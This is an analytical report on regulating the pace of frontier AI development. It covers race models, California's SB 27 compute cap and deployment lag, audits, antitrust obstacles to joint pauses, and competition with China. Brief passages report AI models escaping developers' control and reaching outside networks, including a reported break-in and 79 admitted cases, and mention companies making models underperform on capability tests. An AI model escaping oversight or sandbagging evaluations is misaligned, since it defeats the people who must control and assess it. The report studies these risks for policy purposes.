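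The experiment gives some evidence that people match a rival's risky behaviour. It can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a competitor. It is also weak evidence about whether companies would keep an agreement, since the players couldn't make one and a setback hurt only the winner instead of everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns next.

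In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and versions with up to five companies. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but could not keep track of the race or work out their expected payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how a company would behave.

### Who would a rule have to cover?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable firm. If a rule covers every leading firm but one, that firm can pull ahead and create nearly as much danger as before. The others then have less reason to obey, because they give up profits without becoming much safer.

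Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, which adds no danger while the leader is still in front. This supports exempting small developers that are well behind from partial pacing, provided the rule applies to them before they overtake the leader. However, the leader has to accept losing its advantage, and it may refuse if its lead is valuable enough.

A partial regime can also fail to limit the activity that matters. The firms in the model have a single speed, and each can see the resulting capability. If a real rule limited only computing power and one company advanced quickly through better algorithms, its rivals might suspect it of cheating or decide that the limit wasn't protecting them. Companies would therefore need some evidence about each other's capabilities as well as their chips.

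### Changing the payoff or limiting the speed

A flipped metric could weaken the reasons to race. In the example, racing and pacing are both equilibria at a hazard of 8%. Suppose customers began to care less about having the most capable model, so that α fell from 0.30 to 0.19 and β from 0.20 to 0.10. The upper cutoff would fall from 12% to 7.6%, below the 8% hazard, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

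In Gan's model, no rule limits how fast developers can go. If arriving early becomes half as decisive for winning the prize, the share of computing power spent on research still falls from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk fell only to 54%, because the labs also raised their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk was 4%. A safety score would therefore slow the race more if it reduced what a company gains by being first. For example, customers could refuse to switch to a new model until it had passed an independent test.

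Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord can reduce risk but won't slow the race.

A speed rule does not change α, β or the prize. If it held both firms to a speed of 0.6 in the example, neither could exceed the safety threshold. How much enforcement it would need depends on how dangerous the firms think AI is. If they put the hazard at 2%, both would rather race, so the rule would need constant enforcement. If they put it at 8%, each is willing to pace if it believes the other will, so the rule is needed mainly to give them that assurance. The same law could therefore be hard to enforce now and much easier to enforce after a frightening incident.

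### Two firms, a known threshold and the same beliefs

There are more than two frontier developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh explain that their argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if everyone sees each stop immediately. Each firm then knows that if it stops, the rest will see this and stop too. But one firm that hides its work, or refuses to stop, can keep the others from stopping. Risk also tends to rise with the number of labs. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In the University of Chicago model, risk also rises as firms enter.

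Nobody knows where the safety threshold is. Two companies might both intend to keep to it but place it differently, so that one sees the other's normal progress as cheating. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, any departure from pacing sets off a permanent race, so a single misunderstanding could start one. A temporary response to a suspected breach would make such mistakes less damaging. A limit on computing power is easier to agree on because both sides can count chips, though it may allow much more or much less progress than is safe.

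Companies may also disagree about the danger. In the example, a firm that puts the hazard at 2% will race. A rival that puts it at 8% would prefer that both pace, but it races too because it can't persuade the first firm. The least worried company near the frontier therefore sets the pace. This is why Mark Zuckerberg's objection to a coordinated slowdown matters, even if most other leaders want one. Better public evidence about the risks might bring companies' estimates closer together, but it would make pacing easier only if it showed that the danger was high enough.

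Finally, both firms in the model have the same top speed, so a secret lead stays the same size once the rival starts racing. With recursive self-improvement, the lead could grow instead. Firms would then gain more from cheating, and the hidden periods in the table above would be too long.

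## Can a pacing rule be written into law and checked?

A law can assure each developer that its rivals are also going slowly only if someone can detect violations. California may soon test whether this is possible. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap on R&D compute with a deployment lag. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Two days later, Lifland and colleagues published a detailed analysis of the bill. They had advised the Secure AI Project on it and want it to pass, so their long list of its weaknesses is more persuasive than their praise.

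### What SB 27 would require

The bill's main limits apply to "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Becker said this would cover the five labs moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

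The 10²⁵ threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, California's existing frontier law. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (word fragment) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

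The cap limits the share of computing power that a covered company may use for frontier R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The lag starts when a company last changes a model's weights. During the lag, the company may train the model further, test it, sell it or use it for safety and security. But it can't use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

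Because the clock restarts after every change, a company couldn't avoid the wait by making small upgrades, but the rule also gives it a reason to delay safety fixes. If the company finds a safety fault two weeks before a model's waiting period ends, retraining the model to fix the fault would restart the wait, so the company might postpone the fix. Lawmakers could exempt small safety repairs, though somebody would have to check that a repair didn't also make the model more capable.

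The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage or the lag's length. Its main dates are already set:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | The legislative session begins in earnest |
| April 1, 2027 | The cap and the lag take effect |
| July 2027 | The state's emergency services office gains further powers to limit AI progress |
| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of companies' reports becomes mandatory |

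From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. It would also review the cap and lag every quarter, according to Focal News. These powers would let the state correct a badly chosen figure without passing another law, but they would also give a disaster-response agency a lot of influence over a very technical industry.

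Covered companies would also have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" describing their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing power, and employee survey results on how much AI helps with their work.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. A court could order a company to stop breaking the rules and fine it up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of its global annual revenue if that is more. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million over a year, or about 0.7% of revenue. A company might pay that to get ahead. If the percentage were set at 0.1%, the maximum would be $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year.

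As of early December, the bill was only a proposal. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so an April start would normally require an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the departing governor, Gavin Newsom, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, support new AI rules, though that doesn't commit either of them to this bill.

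### Doing research with small models

The most serious loophole is the exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer. A company could use a new model below this threshold immediately, and Lifland and colleagues think such a model can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would leave available for research.

The size of this loophole depends on how quickly training methods improve, because the threshold measures the computation used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. If training hypothetically became ten times more efficient each year, a new model trained with 10²⁵ operations would match a year-old model trained with 10²⁶. At a hypothetical threefold improvement each year, it would match one trained with 3 × 10²⁵.

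The exemption may also weaken the cap, if research with small models doesn't count as frontier R&D. It may let companies avoid the main rules too, because the $1 billion test counts only R&D spending on models above the threshold. A company that spent $5 billion on research, but only $900 million of it on models above the threshold, could remain outside those rules.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If lawmakers removed it but kept a $1 billion threshold that counted all AI research spending, ordinary startups would still be unrestricted. If a capability test replaced the operations threshold, the rule would track the danger more closely, but companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

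### Choosing how to count

SB 27 measures computing power in operations and lets each company choose how to count them. That choice could determine whether a company complies with the cap.

Suppose a company has 1,000 identical chips and uses 300 for research. If it counts the operations each chip could perform at full speed, research takes 30% of the total. But chips rarely run at full speed. If the research chips run at 40% of their maximum and the other 700, which serve customers, run at 10%, research accounts for 120 of every 190 operations actually performed, or 63%, but the company would report 30%.

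The company could lower the figure further by doing its research on chips that perform fewer operations per second but have fast memory, which can make them just as useful for running AI agents. In another invented example, if it used 300 chips rated at half the speed of the others, research would fall to 150 out of 850 units, or 18%. The company would then comply with a 25% cap without giving up any research. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to do this, which also makes the rule unfair.

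The state could reduce this problem by requiring every company to use the same method. For example, it could weight each chip by its rental price, since customers pay more for chips that do more useful work. No weighting would suit every task, but companies couldn't choose the weighting that gave them the lowest number.

A percentage cap also favors companies that already have many customers. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips may use 150,000 for research, while one with 100,000 chips may use 15,000. A lab that spends more than $1 billion on research but sells nothing would have to find another use for 85% of its chips. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supported other parts of the bill but worried about using a percentage cap.

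### Moving the work elsewhere

A startup could use a covered company's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and the startup's work wouldn't count towards the covered company's cap. Selling the model to the startup would count as serving a customer. Lifland and colleagues mainly worry that the results would then get back to the covered company.

Lawmakers could attribute research to any company that pays for it or receives exclusive rights to the results. That would cover ordinary contracting, but not a startup that works independently for a year and then sells itself to a lab. And if the startup publishes a better training method, every lab can read about it. Banning such publication would restrict ordinary science, so it seems unavoidable that labs will benefit from some research the cap doesn't count. The regulator could tighten the cap if progress remained too fast.

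Lifland and colleagues like the bill's definition of the lag but think it may be too vague to enforce. For instance, a new model might fix a bug in a company's safety tests, and the company's engineers might later use the corrected tests to choose between training methods. The company could plausibly argue either way about whether the model had materially improved the training process. Examples in the law or in official guidance would help both the company and the auditor.

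### Eighteen months without an auditor

The cap would start 18 months before independent verification became mandatory. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself. It would receive monthly figures from the companies, which would choose their own counting methods and have a strong incentive to report low numbers.

This delay is particularly hard to defend because Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best AI researchers soon. On their forecasts, the most important part of the race could be over before anybody had to check a report.

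Checking takes time to set up because the state needs to hire people, agree on a method and protect trade secrets. But it could demand original records from the first day and let auditors go through them later. A company that misreported its figures in April 2027 would know that somebody might discover it in 2028. That deters cheating only if the fines outweigh the benefit of a year's lead, and a fine can't undo whatever the company has built.

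### The companion bill and the case against

A second bill, AB 1, would provide some of what SB 27 lacks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the same day as SB 27, with the same sponsors. It would revise SB 53 and require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before they use a model internally or release it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), state-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

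Mowshowitz endorses both bills but expects a harder debate over SB 27. He writes that a year ago he wouldn't have supported a bill like it, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that waiting is the bigger risk. Someone who doesn't share that forecast still has his earlier reason to oppose the bill.

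He also expects critics to call the bills regulatory capture. That charge doesn't fit the bills well, since their strictest rules apply only to the largest labs and would put them at a disadvantage. But a law can still help an incumbent indirectly. A percentage cap lets the company with the most customers keep the most research chips, and a lab approaching the $1 billion threshold might decide to stay below it.

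The early reactions Mowshowitz collected were mostly favorable. Two OpenAI employees, Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao, welcomed the bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support them. All three already take AI risk seriously, so their support is weak evidence of how their employers or the wider business lobby will respond.

The legislature is also considering stricter bills than SB 27. Mowshowitz notes that SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily halt self-improving AI and require plans for emergency shutdowns. Another proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, while SB 27 has no criminal penalties. The stricter bills could make SB 27 look like a compromise, or divide the votes of lawmakers who want to act.

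### Amodei's principles and the federal question

Amodei lists five principles in what he calls an early outline of possible legislation. Together, the two California bills cover much of the same material.

| Amodei's principle | Closest provision in California |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | AB 1's assessments before internal use or release |
| Testing and auditing | AB 1's independent evaluations, and SB 27's verified reports |
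| Embedded evaluators | AB 1's state-assigned evaluators |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | SB 27's deployment lag and compute cap |
| Pacing the frontier | SB 27's adjustable limits, and AB 1's emergency orders |

AB 1 and SB 27 don't exactly match Amodei's position. He writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models, while AB 1 also covers models that a company uses only internally. His waiting period would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, while SB 27's would apply after any change to the weights.

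A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress enacted it in mid-2027, California couldn't enforce a conflicting pacing rule until mid-2030. No one had formally introduced the draft by early December, and Newsweek reported only that it "could" conflict with some of California's proposals.

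Supporters of a national law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in different states. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, would set uniform standards in similar areas and add independent audits. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says regulation has to keep up "without undermining American innovation". None of the standards described in that article would limit how fast a company develops AI.

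A national pacing rule would be better than a Californian one in most respects, because it would reach every American developer and a company couldn't escape it by moving to another state. But a national law that removes state rules without replacing them would leave companies in their current position. Bonta said he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to act.

The White House has so far relied on the promises in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for safety controls, audits and, according to Amodei, industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

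### Could the government impose pacing under existing law?

A president who wanted to act quickly might look first at the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. A lawyer could argue that computing power is a facility and that moving it away from dangerous research promotes national defense. That reading would stretch the law, because Congress wrote it mainly to get things made and restricted the president's power to control ordinary civilian markets.

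The act's powers to collect information fit better. In 2023, President Biden used them to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A future president could use the same powers to demand records of how companies divide their computing power. That would give the government much of the information in SB 27's reports, but it would not set a cap.

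Other federal laws cover less of the problem. Export controls can stop a company from sending chips or model weights abroad, but they aren't designed to limit what it trains at home. Emergency economic powers depend on a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction, so they are poorly suited to an American company using its own chips. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised that it waited 60 days before using new models for research but didn't, the commission could plausibly call that deception. Such enforcement might make voluntary promises more binding, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

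Stretching these laws to cover pacing would probably be challenged in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Capping research at companies worth trillions of dollars would surely qualify. So existing law is a decent basis for demanding information and punishing broken promises, but a weak one for a lasting cap or lag.

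States can sue over harm that has already happened. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Focal News, OpenAI has since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of models or models reached networks outside the company. A successful suit might make companies test more carefully, which would slow them a little. But a judge deciding whether OpenAI was negligent last summer isn't well placed to decide how many chips the company should use for research next year.

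### What embedded evaluators would see

A visiting auditor sees what a company prepares for the visit, but an embedded evaluator with employee-like access could read internal messages, attend research meetings, look at training plans and test models months before release. This access matters because most of the proposed rules depend on the purpose of the work, which people discuss with colleagues.

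Suppose a company says it is using a new model only for safety tests. An evaluator could look up which teams have access to the model, read a sample of their requests and ask the researchers what they did with the answers. If the team that designs training methods sent the model 40,000 requests last week, the company would have to explain why. Hiding such use would require many employees to keep quiet or move their conversations elsewhere, and any of them might report it. AB 1 would strengthen protections for such whistleblowers.

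Outsiders have already found problems that companies missed, such as the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood Research discovered at OpenAI. Searching for security flaws is easier than checking a pacing rule, because nobody at the company benefits from leaving the flaws in place.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with them. He describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalize. The value of these actions depends on what the evaluators can see and publish, and on whether Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. A law like AB 1 would take away Anthropic's choice to end the arrangement.

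### What compute records can and can't show

Large companies keep detailed records of their chips because the chips are expensive and teams compete for them. The software that assigns jobs typically records who started each one, how many chips it used and for how long. An auditor could add up the jobs and compare the total with the company's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. If a company owned 500,000 chips and its records accounted for only 400,000, the auditor could ask about the other 100,000.

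An auditor could also check the share of computing that a company claims to use for customers. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Processing 10¹⁵ customer tokens in a month on a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company reported 4 × 10²⁶ operations for customers, it would need to explain half of them. Long documents could be an innocent reason, since they take extra computing, but the company might also be using "customer" chips to generate training data for its next model.

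These checks are best at catching large discrepancies. They are much worse at showing what a job was for, since a training run looks the same in the records whether the company calls it safety research or product development. The records also omit work on chips the company doesn't own, unless the auditor can see its contracts and payments.

Records of computing use also can't show how much a company learned. One team might use 10,000 chips on an idea that fails, while another uses 100 to discover a method that doubles the efficiency of every later run. A company could therefore obey the cap and still advance faster than lawmakers intended. For this reason, SB 27's reports would include capabilities and staff surveys as well as computing power. If a company's reported research share fell by half but its models kept improving as quickly as before, an evaluator should look for a better algorithm,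 hidden research or a mistake in the original estimate.

Checking a deployment lag requires different evidence. An auditor would want logs of every internal use of a new model, and some way to tell whether an engineer had copied its suggestions into a research project. The auditor can use the logs to show that a banned team used the model, but can't easily use them to show that an idea in a later experiment came from it. A company could make the check easier by blocking research teams' access to new models, but then those teams couldn't use them for permitted safety work.

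### Who would check the evaluators?

Bank supervision is a useful precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest ones. The examiners can inspect internal records and require a bank to fix problems, and fees from the banks pay for the work. For a year after leaving the agency, senior examiners are legally barred from taking a job at a bank they supervised. California could copy all of this, charging every covered developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. Becker said the cost of SB 27's independent evaluations was still under discussion.

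Bank supervision can fail even when supervisors have plenty of information. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not grasped how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and had not moved fast enough once they identified them. Their access gave them the information, but they still needed the confidence to act on it against a company that seemed to be doing well. An AI evaluator who recommends halting a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would face at least as much pressure.

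Evaluators would also lack the clear standard that bank examiners have. An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. An evaluator can check a 15% cap without measuring that risk, which is a good argument for starting with rules about computing power. The evaluator would still need to understand the research well enough to challenge the company's labels.

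Few people can do this work, and the companies want to hire them too. If five developers each needed a team of ten, the state would have to find 50 experts, many of whom could earn far more at the labs they were inspecting. They might also share those labs' outlook or hope to work there later. Rotating evaluators between companies would make them less likely to become friendly with any one company, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes embedding them worthwhile.

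Publishing evaluators' findings would help outsiders judge the evaluators. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, partly because publishing them could start a run on the bank. AI companies have a different reason for secrecy, since a report might reveal a training method or an unpatched security flaw. An evaluator could leave those details out and still publish how many chips it accounted for, which records the company refused to provide, and whether the company fixed last quarter's problems.

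## Do competition law and foreign rivals rule out a slowdown?

Even if evaluators could check compliance with a pacing rule perfectly, critics would still have two objections. US law may forbid competitors to agree on a slower pace, and Chinese companies might overtake American ones that slowed down.

### Why an agreement to go slowly may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se and consider no justification for them. Agreements to limit output are normally among these. If two bakeries agree to bake half as much bread so that they can charge more, they can't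 defend the agreement by arguing that people would be healthier eating less bread. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might also treat it as illegal per se.

Arguing that the pause makes people safer may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that low bids would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this defense. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because a company that loses a private suit has to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government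 doesn't.

Antitrust enforcers also have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to limit competition on pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down might likewise stop competing on safety.

The legal risk depends on how the companies slow down.

| Arrangement | What the companies agree on | Legal risk |
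|---|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Nothing | Low |
| Companies share safety tests or standards | How to test, but not how fast to develop | Usually manageable |
| Each company signs with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Indirectly, to stop when a rival's model fails | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement | When to stop and restart | High |
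| A law orders them all to slow down | Nothing | Little |

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the auditor version. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. Each company has a contract only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still reduces what its rivals can sell.

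Felstead points out that a pause works best with firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating. But the same features would prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

Joint safety research is much easier to defend. A 1984 federal law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages if the companies register the venture. But it doesn't cover a promise to restrict the other research each company does on its own, and pacing would require such a promise.

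### The subscribers' suit

On September 18, less than a week after Amodei published his September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers of all four in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. They say the agreement largely took place on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the essay. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, which a judge would first have to approve. The companies had not commented by the day after the filing.

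According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies control its safety.

The agreement will probably be the hardest thing to prove. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust complaint has had to give facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior alone is not enough. Several executives endorsed the same essay within hours, which is suggestive, but none of them named a speed or a date in the replies the press quoted. The complaint also cites the employees' statement from July. That seems weaker, because the employees were asking for government support, and US law generally protects competitors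 who lobby together. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, even though nobody can observe how good the models would otherwise have been.

### A waiver, guidance or a law?

Amodei had expected legal trouble and asked officials to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

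They may both be right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI can let in evaluators or pause a training run without asking anyone. A shared limit on speed is legally riskier, and even Amodei's waiver might not be enough, because permission to discuss a compute cap may not include permission to adopt one.

Regulators could offer guidance instead of a waiver. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like the guidelines to say when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies a little, but guidelines don't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so they wouldn't have prevented the September suit.

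The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by giving companies a defense against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defense. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. However, a president would have to want the agreement, and President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy".

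His administration has preferred shared standards, such as those in the voluntary White House accord, which also covers board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Since the accord doesn't limit development, it raises few antitrust problems.

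Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private pact, but a law requiring a slowdown avoids most of the difficulty, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals. A state law could work too, as long as the state sets and supervises the limits itself instead of leaving companies to negotiate them. The main obstacle to legal limits is finding enough votes to pass them.

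### Does pacing protect the leading companies?

Many critics see the calls for pacing as a way for leading AI developers to shut out competitors. When Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing of powerful models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this accusation, stressing how much money Amodei has at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market while Amodei called for restraint.

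Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in September, worries more about the result of safety rules than the motive behind them. He argues that the rules would leave AI "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly", and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its harmful uses.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology, and that in 2017 he hoped to make rival organizations cooperate.

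This is convincing evidence that the warnings are sincere. It doesn't rebut Petti, because sincere people can still propose rules that suit their own companies. To judge whether a rule does that, we have to look at whom it slows down.

Suppose a company is three months behind the leader. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the company needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. If the rule halves only the leader's speed, the company catches up with the leader in six months. A rule that exempts smaller developers therefore helps challengers, at least until they grow large enough for it to apply to them.

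An exemption for startups has to cover the compliance paperwork as well as the limit itself. An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei wants to exempt young companies that aren't at the frontier, but startups dispute that revenue-based exemptions spare them compliance costs. For example, a startup that builds on a covered company's model may have to help that company show what its customers use the model for.

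Open-weight developers could suffer more than anyone from badly designed rules, even if nobody is trying to hurt them:

- Under a compute cap, a company can do more research if it also runs many chips for customers. Other people run an open-weight developer's models, so it may have few customer chips to count.
- Under a safety gate, a developer may have to promise to monitor its model or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
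- A deployment lag burdens open-weight developers less, but publishing a model defeats much of its purpose, since every other lab can immediately use the model for research.

Lawmakers could fix the first problem by counting chips that other companies use to run the developer's models. The second is harder to fix because releasing a model's weights really is riskier than selling access to it, if the model is dangerous enough that someone might need to withdraw it.

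The charge is partly right about some designs, but it is mostly wrong as an objection to a slowdown in general. Anyone who suspects the big labs' motives should want lawmakers rather than the labs to write the rule, and should support stricter limits on the leading companies than on those behind them.

### Would the US lose its lead?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). How much such a handicap would matter depends on the size of the U.S. lead.

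Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the best US models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It says the US could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. The US is further ahead in computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a study's estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants the government to restrict them, so it has an interest in how people see this gap.

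The paper also argues that the world might not be any safer if American companies slowed down and less careful ones took the lead. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models.

Alexander addressed this objection in an earlier essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from a tenfold US advantage in computing power, which he thought was worth one to two years of progress. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

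That works for the laws he had in mind, which mostly required testing and disclosure, but not for a strict compute cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 15%, less than a quarter of the original amount. If every US lab did this and Chinese labs didn't, a tenfold US advantage in research computing would shrink to about 2.3-fold. Alexander thought selling China advanced chips would cut the US advantage to about twofold, and he called that extremely bad.

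But the US would still own the chips. If Chinese models came too close, the government could lift the cap and let companies move their chips back to research, whereas it can't get back chips it has let China buy. Lifland has a similar fallback if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race. He would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down in the meantime. Both plans depend on knowing how good China's unreleased models are.

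### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Chinese labs may depend on American progress. A developer can learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such good answers. US companies forbid rivals from doing it, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the ban. Chinese developers also use American models to help with their research.

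*America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, concludes that if Chinese labs mainly follow American ones, slowing the American labs might slow both without a treaty. People who say both that China depends on American models and that it would race ahead without them need to explain how both can be true.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a rule delays US progress by D months, and a fraction c of that delay passes on to China, then

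remaining lead = current lead − (1 − c) × D.

The table uses delays close to the earlier estimates, about four months for a 60-day deployment lag and a year for a 15% compute cap. The six-month lead is one reading of Anthropic's "several months", and 18 months is the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for.

| Share of the delay that passes on to China | 4-month delay, 6-month lead | 12-month delay, 6-month lead | 12-month delay, 18-month lead |
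|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months left | China 6 months ahead | 6 months left |
| Half | 4 months left | Level | 12 months left |
| 80% | About 5 months left | About 4 months left | About 16 months left |

The US seems able to slow down briefly without falling behind China, even if China doesn't slow down at all. It could slow down by a year only if its lead is long or if its slowdown also delays China by much of that year. With a six-month lead, a five-year US slowdown would have to delay China by at least four and a half years, or 90% of the US delay. This is why Lifland, who wants a slowdown of many years, thinks the US probably needs an agreement with China.

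Nobody has a good measurement of c. *America First* repeats one researcher's rough estimate of how much Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, owes to American models, but calls its argument speculation. It also says that Chinese teams are very talented and invented several techniques that US labs now use. The fraction would probably fall over time, because as Chinese models approached the American ones, their developers would have less to copy and would have to rely more on their own research.

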